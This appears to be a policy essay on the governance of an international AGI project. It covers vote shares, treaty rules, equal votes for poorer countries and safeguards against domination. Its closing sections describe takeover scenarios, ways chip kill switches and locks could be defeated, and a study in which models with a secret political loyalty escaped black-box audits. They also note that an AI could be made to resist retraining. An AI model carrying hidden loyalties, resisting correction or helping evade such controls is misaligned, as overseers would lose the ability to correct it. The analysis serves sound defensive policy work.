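
Members must also adopt a scaling policy by two-thirds, and AI development has to follow it.

The list does not include the size and timing of training runs or the budget. Changing the limit on training outside the project appears to be an ordinary decision, as does permitting a company to exceed it. Intelsat's list was almost the reverse, requiring allied votes for budgets, contracts and the choice of satellite but not for broad policy. MacAskill's list protects other members well against misuse of a finished model, but gives them less say over how fast the project builds the next one. A scaling policy could fill much of that gap if it specified in advance which test results would stop a run. If the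 policy were vague, Washington would decide how to interpret it, because it controls the majority.

### Working through the votes

With 52%, the United States can pass every ordinary decision alone. It can also veto every major decision, because those require two-thirds and all the other holders together have 48%.

The United States needs another 14.7 points to pass a major decision. The other eight founders have 15, so the nine together reach 67%, just above the 66.7% threshold, and outsiders can't stop them as long as they stay united. If China bought the whole 23% and every country in good standing voted with it, they would have 33% and still lose. The United States could also get its 14.7 points from later investors and pass a major decision against the wishes of the other eight founders.

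Some of the equity will not vote, contrary to the assumption so far, because companies' shares have no votes and the 23% will take time to sell. The result then depends on whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity or of voting equity, which the draft leaves open. If it means voting equity, the United States, with 52% of all equity, has two-thirds alone once 22% or more of the equity is non-voting (52 ÷ 78).

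| Who holds the remaining 33% | Equity with votes | American share of the votes | Two-thirds of voting equity | Two-thirds of all equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only, all with votes | 100 points | 52% | The US needs 14.7 more points | The US needs 14.7 more points |
| Companies own the 23%; the 10% has votes | 77 points | 67.5% | The US decides alone | The US needs 14.7 of the other 25 points |
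| Companies own the 23%; the 10% has no votes | 67 points | 77.6% | The US decides alone | The US needs 14.7 of the other 15 points |

The draft does not say whether unsold shares count towards the total. If they do not, the lower rows also describe the project's first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23%. The United States could then choose the developer, set the limits on the AI's values and amend the treaty by itself before any later investor had a vote. If unsold shares do count, the bottom row is close to unanimity, since losing almost any founder's vote would block a major decision.

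MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, which would settle most of this. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the United States would always need the support of at least five of the other eight, and any four of them could block it, however the votes were counted. The draft treaty leaves this condition out and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The omission looks like an oversight, since MacAskill calls the text work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The treaty should include the condition, because it is the only rule in the plan that reliably gives the other founders a say on major decisions.

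Another fix would be to use Intelsat's method and require the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's by 12.5 points. This rule works the same way whether or not companies own much of the equity. It would be weaker than the rule about founders, though, because the extra points could come from any investor with votes.

### The argument for an American majority

MacAskill defends the 52% as realistic. The United States dominates the world economy and AI in particular, and he thinks the likeliest alternative to a joint project is American domination through private companies or through a partnership between them and the government. Other countries would be better off with a minority stake and a say in major decisions. An American majority on ordinary matters also makes decisions faster. He thinks most of the benefit of a hub comes from a monopoly on developing AGI and a check against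 the leading country becoming a dictatorship, and that founders should look for the most politically feasible deal that secures both. He accepts that limiting the founders to a small group is unjust to most of the world's population.

The proposed 52% is already a concession by the United States, because Intelsat's method would give it a larger share. If votes were tied to computing power, as Intelsat once tied them to telephone traffic, the United States would start with about 72%, based on Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of where the chips have gone, and could pass a two-thirds vote alone.

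The defence is weakest on the allies' share of the votes. In 1964 the founding countries other than the United States had 39%, and would have kept at least 32% after every possible newcomer had joined, even though they had no rival system to threaten Washington with. In MacAskill's plan, eight countries that include indispensable suppliers of the chip industry get 15%. They could probably get more, and MacAskill half admits this when he advises the smaller democracies to form a coalition before they approach the United States. A larger allied stake would also give the project a safer margin, because 67% is only a third of a point above two-thirds.

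A broader objection is that nine rich allies would permanently govern the most important technology in the world, and nobody outside the group has a reason to agree. MacAskill can answer that countries in good standing would get profits and access to models, and that they have no say over American companies today. But they would give up the right to train whatever they like and the choice among several competing suppliers, both of which they have now. This may be a good trade for a country that expects to depend on the United States anyway, but it is a bad one for a country such as China, which would give up a real chance of building frontier AI in return for votes that could not block anything the founders agreed on.

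The opposite worry is that the plan asks too much of the United States. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield lists several ways to govern a joint project, including vetoes for a few powers as in the UN Security Council, one vote per country, and a system like the IMF's. But he thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and notify or consult its partners, who would have no explicit right to decide anything. This forecast is plausible, given how far ahead American companies are. MacAskill would reply that the United States wants things from its partners, such as money, researchers and priority access to advanced chips, and that his terms leave it in charge of nearly everything.

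The AGI company that Bostrom proposes would separate money from control more thoroughly than MacAskill's plan does. In his example, shares come in three classes, with one, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the company in top-class shares and the public held the rest in the lowest class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. A hub could instead use share classes to limit a large investor's control. It could sell the United States a large share of the profits and cap its votes at a lower percentage, as Intelsat's 1973 treaty did. This might suit a government that mainly wants a return on its investment, but not one that wants control.

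MacAskill tentatively considers the idea feasible and desirable, but he has grown more hesitant since he first wrote the plan, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of this work as part of a line of research that the organisation does not currently plan to continue.

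### The promise to renegotiate

The 1964 Intelsat treaty required its committee to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, including the full range of members' opinions. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, aiming to have the permanent arrangements in force by the start of 1970. These had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments, and let every party contribute to general policy.

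Both sides could accept this because both expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The Europeans would bargain from a stronger position later. The Americans would have control in the early years, when the members were going to choose the type of satellite, and they cared less about what came afterwards. American negotiators tried to make the temporary phase as long as they could. Talks on the permanent terms began in February 1969, and the terms took effect four years later, three years behind schedule. The old terms stayed in force until then, which benefited the United States, but it eventually gave up its majority.

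MacAskill's draft is likewise temporary. Permanent arrangements would follow no more than five years after AGI is developed, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived. He wants to avoid locking in major decisions, and nobody can write good permanent rules for a world with superintelligence before it exists.

The promise is worth less here than it was in 1964, because the balance of power might move the other way. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that if American dominance grows over time, Washington may be less willing to trade later influence for early control. A country that hosts half of the project's computers and holds a majority of its votes could be far stronger five years after AGI than before it. Its partners would then be asking for a fairer deal when they had the least to offer. The early decisions that Washington wanted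 to control in 1964 were about satellite orbits, while those about AGI concern what values the AI has and when to build something more powerful. A new treaty might not be able to undo them.

The trigger also comes late. AI counts as AGI under MacAskill's definition only when it can do nearly all work more cheaply than human experts, so it could automate most AI research, and start an intelligence explosion, well before then. The draft's list of major decisions does not include choosing the committee that rules on the date, so a simple majority might choose it. The draft also does not specify what happens if the deadline passes without a new agreement. If the old terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its 52% of the votes by refusing to settle, since amendments need a two-thirds majority.

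The draft would be better if renegotiation started when AI reached a stated level of ability in AI research, which would come earlier than AGI and which the hub's evaluators would be testing for anyway. The treaty could also say what happens if the talks fail. If the American vote share then fell automatically to 40%, the limit Intelsat's members agreed on, the United States would lose sole control over ordinary decisions but keep its veto over major ones, and it would have a reason to finish the talks on time.

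## Votes for countries with little AI capacity

About nine in ten people live outside the nine countries that would found MacAskill's project. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Most nations would bring little money and few chips to a joint project, so their claim to a vote has to rest on something else.

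### The claim

One argument for giving these countries votes is that they share the risk. If a hub lost control of a superintelligence, the disaster would reach Addis Ababa as surely as Washington. Poor countries might suffer more from lesser disasters, since their hospitals and power companies have less money to spend on defences. This argument is hard to dispute, but it supports votes only on decisions that could lead to catastrophe, not on matters such as which company gets a contract.

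These countries would also be affected by the hub's decisions, since its board would influence which languages the models handled well, which values they had and who could afford them. Countries that disliked the models could not switch to another supplier, because an exclusive hub would have no competitors and its members would have agreed to prevent any from emerging. This is a much stronger reason to give these countries votes in a hub with a ban than in the European plans, which forbid nothing.

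The third ground is that a country's ability to contribute reflects past wealth. Ethiopia has about 1.6% of the world's people and roughly 0.1% of its economic output, so allocating votes by economic size would give it about a sixteenth as many as allocating them by population. Some of the gaps between countries go back to conquest and colonial rule, and a dollar of dues is a greater sacrifice for a poor country than for a rich one. This is the weakest of the three arguments for votes, because the hub needs money for chips now, however countries acquired it. But it undermines the idea that allocating votes by payment is neutral.

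These grounds justify a vote only if people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. Most people accept that principle within a country, but far fewer accept it between countries. The principle also gives the say to people, whereas governments would cast the votes. With one vote per country, the 97 smallest of the UN's 193 members would form a majority with fewer than one in 20 of the world's people, and a dictator's vote may be a poor guide to what the population wants. The argument supports some say for people in countries with little AI capacity, but it doesn't settle what form that should take.

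### The contributors' reply

Large contributors can answer that whoever pays will leave if others can outvote them. Some history supports this. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough literature review, observes that powerful states accepted one vote per country in the UN General Assembly after making sure that its resolutions would not bind them. According to the review, the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor, lost the United States as a member because it would not weight its votes.

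The seabed case is less clear. In 1994 negotiators rewrote the Authority's rules, largely to satisfy the United States, and divided its council into chambers that can each block a decision. The Clinton administration signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it. The United States therefore stayed out even after getting much of the protection it had asked for, which suggests that a good voting rule is not always enough to bring a country in.

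Contributors have most reason to fear that other countries will vote to spend their money or order them to do something dangerous to themselves. A rule that lets small countries block some decisions, but not pass any against the contributors' wishes, removes that fear and so removes one reason to leave the project. However, a country that cannot get its training run approved may also leave, and the United States has enough compute to continue alone.

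That is a reason to keep the blocking power narrow, and the grounds for the claim suggest where to draw the line. Countries with little AI capacity could have a strong say on how much risk the hub may take, the values it trains into its models and the release of model weights, while the contributors decided budgets and contracts among themselves. A contributor that lost a vote on acceptable risk would still be angry, but countries that had not contributed would have no vote on how its money was spent.

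Contributors also need these countries to cooperate. China and India held off joining the Montreal Protocol on ozone until there was a fund to help pay for replacing the banned chemicals. An exclusive hub would have a similar problem, since somebody could build a forbidden cluster in any country with electricity. As the compute limit fell, it would cover smaller clusters that are easier to hide, so a poor country's bargaining position would improve. Denying these countries chips would be an unreliable substitute for offering them votes, because chips can be smuggled.

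### How existing bodies mix equality and money

Most international organisations do not allocate votes by contribution. Forethought reports that, in one post-war sample, about 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted their votes. Those with weighted votes were mostly development banks and bodies that managed commodity trade, while security organisations leaned towards unanimity. A hub would resemble both groups, since it would spend a great deal of money on technology with military uses.

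CERN is the clearest example of equal votes among paying members. Germany supplies about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, like every other member. The founders' choice was controversial, and outside observers had pushed for weighted votes, but the arrangement has lasted. It helps that the members are mostly European and fairly rich, and that losing a vote over a particle accelerator doesn't threaten any country's security. A worldwide AI hub would have none of these advantages.

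Each IMF member has votes in proportion to its quota, which depends mainly on the size of its economy, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member. In 1945 basic votes were about 11% of the total. Their number per country stayed fixed while quotas grew, and by the 2000s their share had fallen to about 2%. A reform that took effect in 2011 roughly tripled them and set them permanently at 5.5% of all votes. Changing the IMF's treaty requires 85% of the votes, so opponents need more than 15% to block a change, which is still well above the share held as basic votes.

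Even a share this small could matter in a hub. In the five-member hub from the earlier examples, A has 52 votes, B 20, C 13, D 10 and E 5. If 100 countries that pay nothing join, and all 105 members split 5.5% of the votes equally, A's share falls to 49.2%. A can then no longer decide ordinary matters alone and needs the support of either one other contributor or 16 of the newcomers. A's negotiators would surely notice this and ask for enough extra votes to restore its majority. The basic votes would then have no effect on decisions that need only a simple majority.

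The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas, has divided votes more equally. When it began in 1977, three groups (industrial countries, oil exporters and other developing countries) each held a third of the votes. In the 1990s the members replaced the groups with membership votes, which they share equally, and contribution votes, which depend on each member's payments.

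Mixing votes this way can leave a small member with no voting power even though its share of the votes rises. If the five-member hub gave out half its votes equally and half by contribution, A would have 36%, B 20%, C 16.5%, D 15% and E 12.5%. E's share would be two and a half times what it would get by contribution alone. Under a simple majority, A could win with B, C or D but not with E alone, and B, C and D could win together without E. Any winning coalition that included E would still win without it, so E would have no voting power.

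The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, uses a double majority when its council cannot reach consensus. A decision then needs the support of countries that make up 60% of the participants and of donors that gave 60% of the contributions. This rule was a compromise between donors, who were used to the World Bank's weighted votes, and developing countries, who wanted the UN's equal votes.

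Other bodies divide power between groups. The Montreal Protocol's fund has a 14-member executive committee, half from developing countries and half from the rest. A contested decision needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group. Forethought notes that the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures investors against political risks, uses extra "parity votes" to give developed and developing countries the same total. These rules work best where members know which group they belong to. In a hub, countries would soon dispute who belongs where, since middle powers such as Brazil or India could argue for a place in either group.

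### Counting twice in the hub

Under the 60/60 rule, a decision in the five-member hub needs 60 of the 100 contribution votes and three of the five members. Every winning coalition must include A, because the other four have only 48 votes between them, and A needs at least two partners. That makes 11 winning coalitions. A is critical in all 11, and B, C, D and E are critical in three each. The Banzhaf index is each member's share of these critical cases, so it is 11/23 for A and 3/23 for each of the others.

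| Rule | A (pays 52%) | B (20%) | C (13%) | D (10%) | E (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by contribution, simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Votes by contribution, 60% needed | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Half equal, half by contribution, simple majority | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 60% of contributions and 60% of members | 47.8% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| One vote each, simple majority | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

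The double majority raises E's voting power from zero to the same level as B's, and the others can never overrule A. This makes it better for A than the half-and-half rule, which gives A a slightly higher power index but lets B, C and D pass measures that A opposes. B has more reason to object, since it pays four times as much as E and gets the same power. A hub that used this rule might have to offer its middle-sized contributors something else, such as data centres or a guaranteed seat on the board.

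Suppose 20 countries that pay nothing join the five contributors in the example. A decision now needs the support of 15 of the 25 members as well as 60% of the money. Even if all five contributors agree, they need ten newcomers to reach 15, so any 11 newcomers can block them. If all members vote independently, A's Banzhaf index drops to 14.1%, B, C and D have 4.4% each, and E and each newcomer have 3.5%. A country that pays nothing would have about four-fifths as much power as one that supplies a fifth of the budget.

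These indices exaggerate the newcomers' power in one way. The newcomers can block spending, but they cannot approve it without A and at least one of B, C and D. This is arguably the right arrangement for decisions about danger, where the default would be not to build. It is a bad rule for ordinary business, because 11 governments could block routine payments, such as the electricity bill, until they were offered a benefit such as a data centre. A contributor that expected many poor countries to join would also have a motive to keep them out, which would defeat the purpose of giving them votes.

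One remedy is to apply the double majority only to a short list of decisions. Another is to group the smaller countries into constituencies with one representative each, as the Global Environment Facility does in its 32-seat council. The number of members' votes would then not grow as more small countries joined, but each country in a constituency would depend on a shared representative to speak for it.

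### Votes by population

Allocating votes by population would answer the objection about tiny countries. India would have about 18% of the votes, China 17%, the United States 4%, and MacAskill's nine founders together a little over 9%. No American government would pay for half of a hub on those terms. Population could still be one half of a double majority, as in the EU's Council, where most laws need the support of 55% of member countries, representing 65% of the EU's people. A rule requiring 60% of contributions and 60% of the population represented in the hub would give Ethiopia far more influence than Luxembourg. It would also give China and India a joint near-veto if every country joined, since they would need the support of countries with only about 5% more of the world's people to block a decision.

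Rufo Guerreschi's *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* (2024) proposes votes that start unequal and become more equal over time. Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for an AI treaty, wants an assembly of states to write the treaty, on the model of the American constitutional convention of 1787, so that no country could veto the process at the start. Richer, more populous and more powerful states would have extra votes until the world closed its gaps in literacy and internet access, which it would have to do within a fixed number of years. By Guerreschi's count, about three billion people cannot read or have no internet connection.

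Literacy is an odd basis for allocating votes. Low literacy may make it harder for citizens to follow a debate about AI, but it is little evidence that their government is worse at judging risks. A better argument for extra votes is that powerful states would not join without them, and this would still apply if everyone could read. It is also unclear what would happen if the set period ended before the gaps closed. A fixed end date would suit poorer countries better than a condition that other countries could delay.

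Timing is a larger problem. Extra votes that last ten years may cover the whole period in which a hub decides whether to build superintelligence, so countries could get equal votes only after the decisions for which equality mattered most.

Phasing votes out can also shift power suddenly. If the five-member hub moved all members to an equal 20% in steady yearly steps over ten years, A's share would fall from 52% to 48.8% in the first year. Under a simple majority, that would cut its Banzhaf index from 100% to 64%. A would foresee this and might refuse the schedule, or rush its most contentious decisions through in the first 12 months. A treaty could avoid the sudden drop by requiring partners' support for major decisions from the beginning.

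### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' assembly bypasses governments. Its organisers choose ordinary people by lot, let them question experts for weeks or months, and ask them for a decision. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has long advocated giving such bodies real power, argued for one in the magazine Noema in September 2026. Brundage has similarly suggested that people chosen by lot might make some of a hub's highest-stakes decisions.

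If the joint project chose 1,000 voting members by lottery from the whole world, in proportion to population, about 178 would come from India, 42 from the United States and 16 from Ethiopia. These members would not answer to a foreign ministry or bargain for a data centre in return for their votes. The Global Assembly, which in 2021 brought together 100 people chosen by lottery to discuss the climate, showed that it is possible to organise such a group across languages and time zones.

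That assembly only gave advice, though, whereas a hub's assembly would need the contributors to obey it. Its members would also depend heavily on the experts who briefed them, and seeing the secret evidence would make them targets for spies. Citizens chosen by lot are therefore poorly suited to approving each training run. They could reasonably answer a broader question that needs no secret evidence, such as how much risk of catastrophe the hub may accept.

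### Money without votes

MacAskill's plan offers countries outside the project a share of the proceeds. It reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. Outside countries would also get cheap, restricted access to the models, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty.

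If all 193 UN members are in good standing and the project distributes $1 trillion in profits in a year, Ethiopia, with about 135 million people, would receive about $1.1 billion. It would hold 0.108% of the equity, with 0.026% from the half shared equally (5% ÷ 193) and 0.082% from the half allocated by population (5% × 135 million ÷ 8.2 billion).

| Country | Population | Share of all equity | Income if profits are $1 trillion | Per person |
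|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 0.92% | $9.2 billion | $6 |
| Ethiopia | 135 million | 0.11% | $1.1 billion | $8 |
| Malawi | 22 million | 0.04% | $390 million | $18 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.026% | $260 million | $26,000 |

Eight dollars a year is under 1% of an Ethiopian's average income. If profits reached $10 trillion, the payment would be $80 a person, useful but not enough to transform the country. The half divided equally among countries would have a stranger effect, making every citizen of Tuvalu comfortably off. If the whole 10% were divided by population, everyone on Earth would receive about $12 at profits of $1 trillion. That seems fairer, though small states might reply that they would then have no reason to sign.

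For comparison, the American 52% would come to about $1,500 per American, though Americans would have paid for their stake and the reserved equity appears to be free.

The reserved shares would not give any country a seat on the board, since even India's 0.92% is below the 1% minimum. A country that wanted a seat would have to compete with companies worth over $1 trillion to buy equity.

A share without a vote also depends on the goodwill of those who have votes. The project's members could keep prices low for their own citizens or reinvest everything in larger training runs, leaving no profits to distribute. The nine founders, voting together, could also rule that a government that had criticised them was no longer in good standing, and cut off its share.

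Company law has dealt with a similar problem, because investors often buy shares that carry no ordinary votes. In many countries, a company cannot take away the rights attached to one class of shares unless the holders of that class agree. A treaty could copy this by requiring two-thirds of the countries that receive the reserved equity to approve any cut in it. It could also require a minimum payout in years when the project makes money. The International Seabed Authority's council goes further by deciding by consensus how to share benefits. Consensus would be too strict a requirement for a hub that had to suspend a cheating member, but a vote among the recipients would not be.

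With these protections, money would answer the argument about past wealth and partly answer the one about living under the results. It would do nothing about the risk. A share of the profits is of little use to a government that thinks a training run might kill its citizens, and a hub that offered only money would be asking that government to give up its objection in advance in return for payment.

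### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) already gives countries with little AI capacity equal votes. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reads the treaty as limiting WAICO to civilian AI. Its tasks include helping members build AI skills, matching those who need technology with those who can supply it, encouraging open-source development and aligning members' rules and technical standards. WAICO is not a hub, because the treaty as described would not pool compute, train frontier models or forbid others from doing so.

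Eight more countries signed at the end of July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 members at that point, with 16 from Asia, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Vietnam. By mid-August China's foreign minister gave the number as 38. SESEC repeats an estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's population, which looks too high. The 37 countries have about 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

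No member of the G7 or the EU has signed on to WAICO, according to Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. India, which also wants to speak for developing countries, has kept its distance too. So WAICO doesn't yet show whether rich democracies would accept equal votes with poor countries.

Each member has one vote in the Council, which makes the decisions. Two-thirds of the members must attend. The Council first tries for consensus, and if every effort fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, at least 20 must attend, and if all 20 vote, 14 must be in favour. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13.) With 38 members, the figures are 26 and 18, so fewer than half of the members could pass a proposal at a meeting with minimum attendance.

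The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that a Council of three could then act with two members present and one vote in favour, though only if the other member present abstained. China's legislature approved the treaty in early November, as Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports, and Russia's government accepted it later that month.

Members have equal votes but pay different dues. Their dues will depend on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council can also adjust dues for a country's level of development and ability to pay. This is close to CERN's system of equal votes and dues based on wealth, but it includes much poorer countries.

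Voluntary contributions may matter more than dues. With the Council's approval, WAICO can accept them from governments, companies and individuals. Sytnik points out that the treaty does not cap one donor's share or require a public register of donations. It also provides for no permanent independent body of scientific experts, though the organisation intends to work on technical standards. China hosts the headquarters, and has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather warning system for 30 of them. A member that hopes for some of these places has a reason not to vote against China, an influence that power indices do not measure.

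China, WAICO's largest member, could offer equal votes without giving up control of anything its companies build. Ethiopia, a founding signatory, has one vote in 38, the same as China and about 24 times the share it would get from MacAskill's reserved equity. But its vote concerns courses, standards and joint projects, and none of the functions that Magliveras lists would let the Council stop a training run at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

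## Keeping the hub and its host from dominating others

A vote in the hub would be worth little to Ethiopia if the country hosting the data centres could seize them. The most serious objection to any hub is that it would put the world's most powerful technology under one organisation, and whoever controlled the only superintelligence might be able to rule everyone else. Someone who thinks this is likely could reasonably prefer today's race, despite its dangers, because several developers would at least limit each other.

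The objection covers three dangers. The host country could seize the hub. The hub's leaders could use its AI to escape the control of the governments they work for. Even if everyone followed the treaty, the members could together dominate the countries outside it.

### How a project could become a government

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. If developers can align AI, somebody has to decide what to align it to. The obvious candidate is the project's board, which would also settle unclear cases and could rewrite the AI's rules. The board would then control the AGI and every system the AGI built. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone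 else from building a rival system. The board might give power back, for instance by publishing the model weights, but nobody could force it to.

To get far enough ahead to dominate others, a hub would need progress that is very fast, continues for a long time and depends little on outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim to know that progress will be like this, and they accept that competitors might soon catch up. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that people and organisations set the pace of change, no project would get that far ahead. But supporters of an exclusive hub can't easily make this argument, because their own case for a monopoly assumes that AI will be extraordinarily powerful.

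### A company, a country or a coalition

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to end up as a world government, because its home state has far more force and can take it over. A company that did become one would govern badly, because its AI would probably obey the chief executive or the largest shareholders, and company boards aren't designed to govern countries. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the state to step in first, which would turn the company into a national project, set up in haste and without foreign partners.

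A national project has no stronger authority above it at home, and secrecy can weaken the checks that do exist. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman did not know about it until President Roosevelt died. He prefers a company with shareholders around the world, partly because the company and the government could check each other, and rich investors in the host country would have a reason to oppose the government seizing it. That protection looks weak if the government expects superintelligence, since it could buy the investors out with a fraction of the proceeds.

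MacAskill and Hadshar use a very simple model to estimate the risk that a coalition's leaders turn the project into an autocracy. If any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to do this, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate, the chance is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four leaders. The model treats the leaders as independent, but authoritarian periods often affect several countries at once. If there is a 5% chance of a crisis in which each leader is 80% likely to turn authoritarian, and the risk at other times is low enough to keep each leader's overall figure at 20%, the chance that all four turn authoritarian is about 2%. That is 13 times as high as in the independent case, but still a tenth of the risk with one leader.

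Protection against a takeover depends on *n*, the number of governments a takeover would need, rather than on how many members the hub has. If the host could keep the machines running without anyone else's help, *n* would be 1, and a hub with nine founders would be no safer than a national project.

A coalition would be harder for other countries to restrain than a single country. They might restrain a single country by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips, but a coalition would have more military force and fewer enemies, and might include the whole chip supply chain. A hub therefore makes it more likely that a group of countries rules the world, though less likely that one person does.

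### If the host keeps the data centres

The safeguards in MacAskill's plan for Forethought are meant to prevent the United States from taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Suppose the hub follows his plan, with half its compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. It builds AGI, and the next morning the American president sends troops into the American sites and declares them national property.

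Safeguards only need to make breaking the agreement unattractive to the host, not impossible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models a country deciding whether to break an AI agreement. Staying in is worth 1 to the country, winning the race that follows a break is worth *W*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *D* is the chance of catastrophe and *P* is the chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, breaking the agreement has the higher expected value when *W* × (1 − *D*) × *P* is greater than 1. With the paper's example values of 1.5 for *W* and 10% for *D*, *P* must be above 74%. If *W* is 3 and *D* is still 10%, *P* only has to be above 37%.

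For the hub, this is an argument for the large American stake in MacAskill's plan, since a host that already owns 52% gains less by taking the rest. It also shows that any safeguard has a limit, because a president who badly wants to rule the world has a very high *W* and might gamble on poor odds.

**Data centres in several countries.** The split would leave the United States with half the hub's machines and, if every site holds a full copy, the model. The other founders would have the same, but the United States hosts most of the world's AI compute, so it could move the model onto chips that now serve ordinary customers. Bostrom points out that a government that can't capture everything may be less tempted to try, and that other governments could seize whatever is on their own soil. Every country with a full copy could therefore also do what the United States does in this example.

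**Kill switches.** MacAskill would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches. If a switch works by sending a stop signal, soldiers can defeat it by cutting a cable. Chips that run only while they keep receiving permission, as in Bostrom's scheme of signed messages, avoid this problem. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which the rules loaded on a chip expire after a set period, for example three months, unless governments sign new ones. A host that seized the hub just after a renewal could use its AGI for three months before the chips locked, which could be long enough to dominate the other countries during an intelligence explosion. Daily renewal would cut this period to a day, but a network fault could then stop the hub.

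Either version has to work while a hostile government controls the building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that people with physical access to chips may alter the locks, and that governments could have strong military and economic reasons to try. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a casing that reveals tampering is enough for inspections, but guaranteeing how chips will be used in future requires one that permanently disables the chip before anyone can extract its secret keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the first kind of casing as highly feasible within one to five years. A kill switch needs the second kind, which would have to resist attacks by states, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists several unsolved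 technical problems.

The founders would also have to trust whoever made the locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor for the chip, which would shut down if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could take apart one in every 1,000 finished chips, which would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored chips. The chance would fall to 0.1% if only one chip were doctored, and Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to get a model out.

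**Divided weights.** MacAskill would encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. Dividing a key this way is ordinary cryptography, but a computer has to decrypt a model to run it. If the AGI is running when the troops arrive, its decrypted weights are already in the chips' memory, and only the chip locks protect them. MacAskill includes the idea only "if technically feasible".

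The host could also train a replacement. The company that built the AGI would probably be American, and its researchers would still know how they did it. At the chip speeds estimated earlier, a million H100s would take nearly ten months to train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. Dividing the weights would give the other founders that long to respond, or less if the United States used more chips.

**Models with no loyalty to one country.** An AI that refused to help conquer the world would be less useful to whoever captured it. The captors could retrain it, though, which usually takes far less compute than training a new model. Developers could try to make the AI resist retraining, but then the hub's own engineers couldn't correct its mistakes.

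The other founders also could not easily confirm that a model had no hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favour one politician in certain conversations and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only question the models, and who didn't know which politician to ask about, did not detect the loyalty. Checking the training data worked better. Frontier models and broader loyalties may differ, but this suggests that evaluators from every member need to see how the hub's developers train a model, as well as the finished model.

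Brundage suggests choosing decision-makers at random. They would not stop the troops, who could act without a vote, but they could help earlier by refusing to approve an AGI until the locks worked. The lottery would have to cover the whole world. If it covered only the nine founders, Americans would be about 45% of the pool and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of being the majority on a panel of 25.

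### The hub's leaders and the countries outside

The same safeguards do different amounts of work against the other two dangers.

| Safeguard | Against a takeover by the hub's leaders | Against members dominating outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | Some, since several governments guard the sites | None |
| Kill switches | Strong, if the locks hold | None, unless outsiders hold switches too |
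| Divided weights | Strong for a stored model, weaker for a running one | None |
| No loyalty to one country or person | Strong, if evaluators can verify it | Little, since the AI could still serve the members as a group |
| Decisions by lot | Some, since plotters can't know whom to bribe | Some, if the lottery covers the world |

The hub's leaders would not need troops to seize control of it, because they would already be inside. Seizing power normally depends on soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse, but AI that did their work would remove that check. Brundage wants any breach of integrity investigated and the leaders replaced if necessary. That rule is sensible for slow abuses, but the kill switches would matter more against a director who moved within days, because people outside the hub would hold them.

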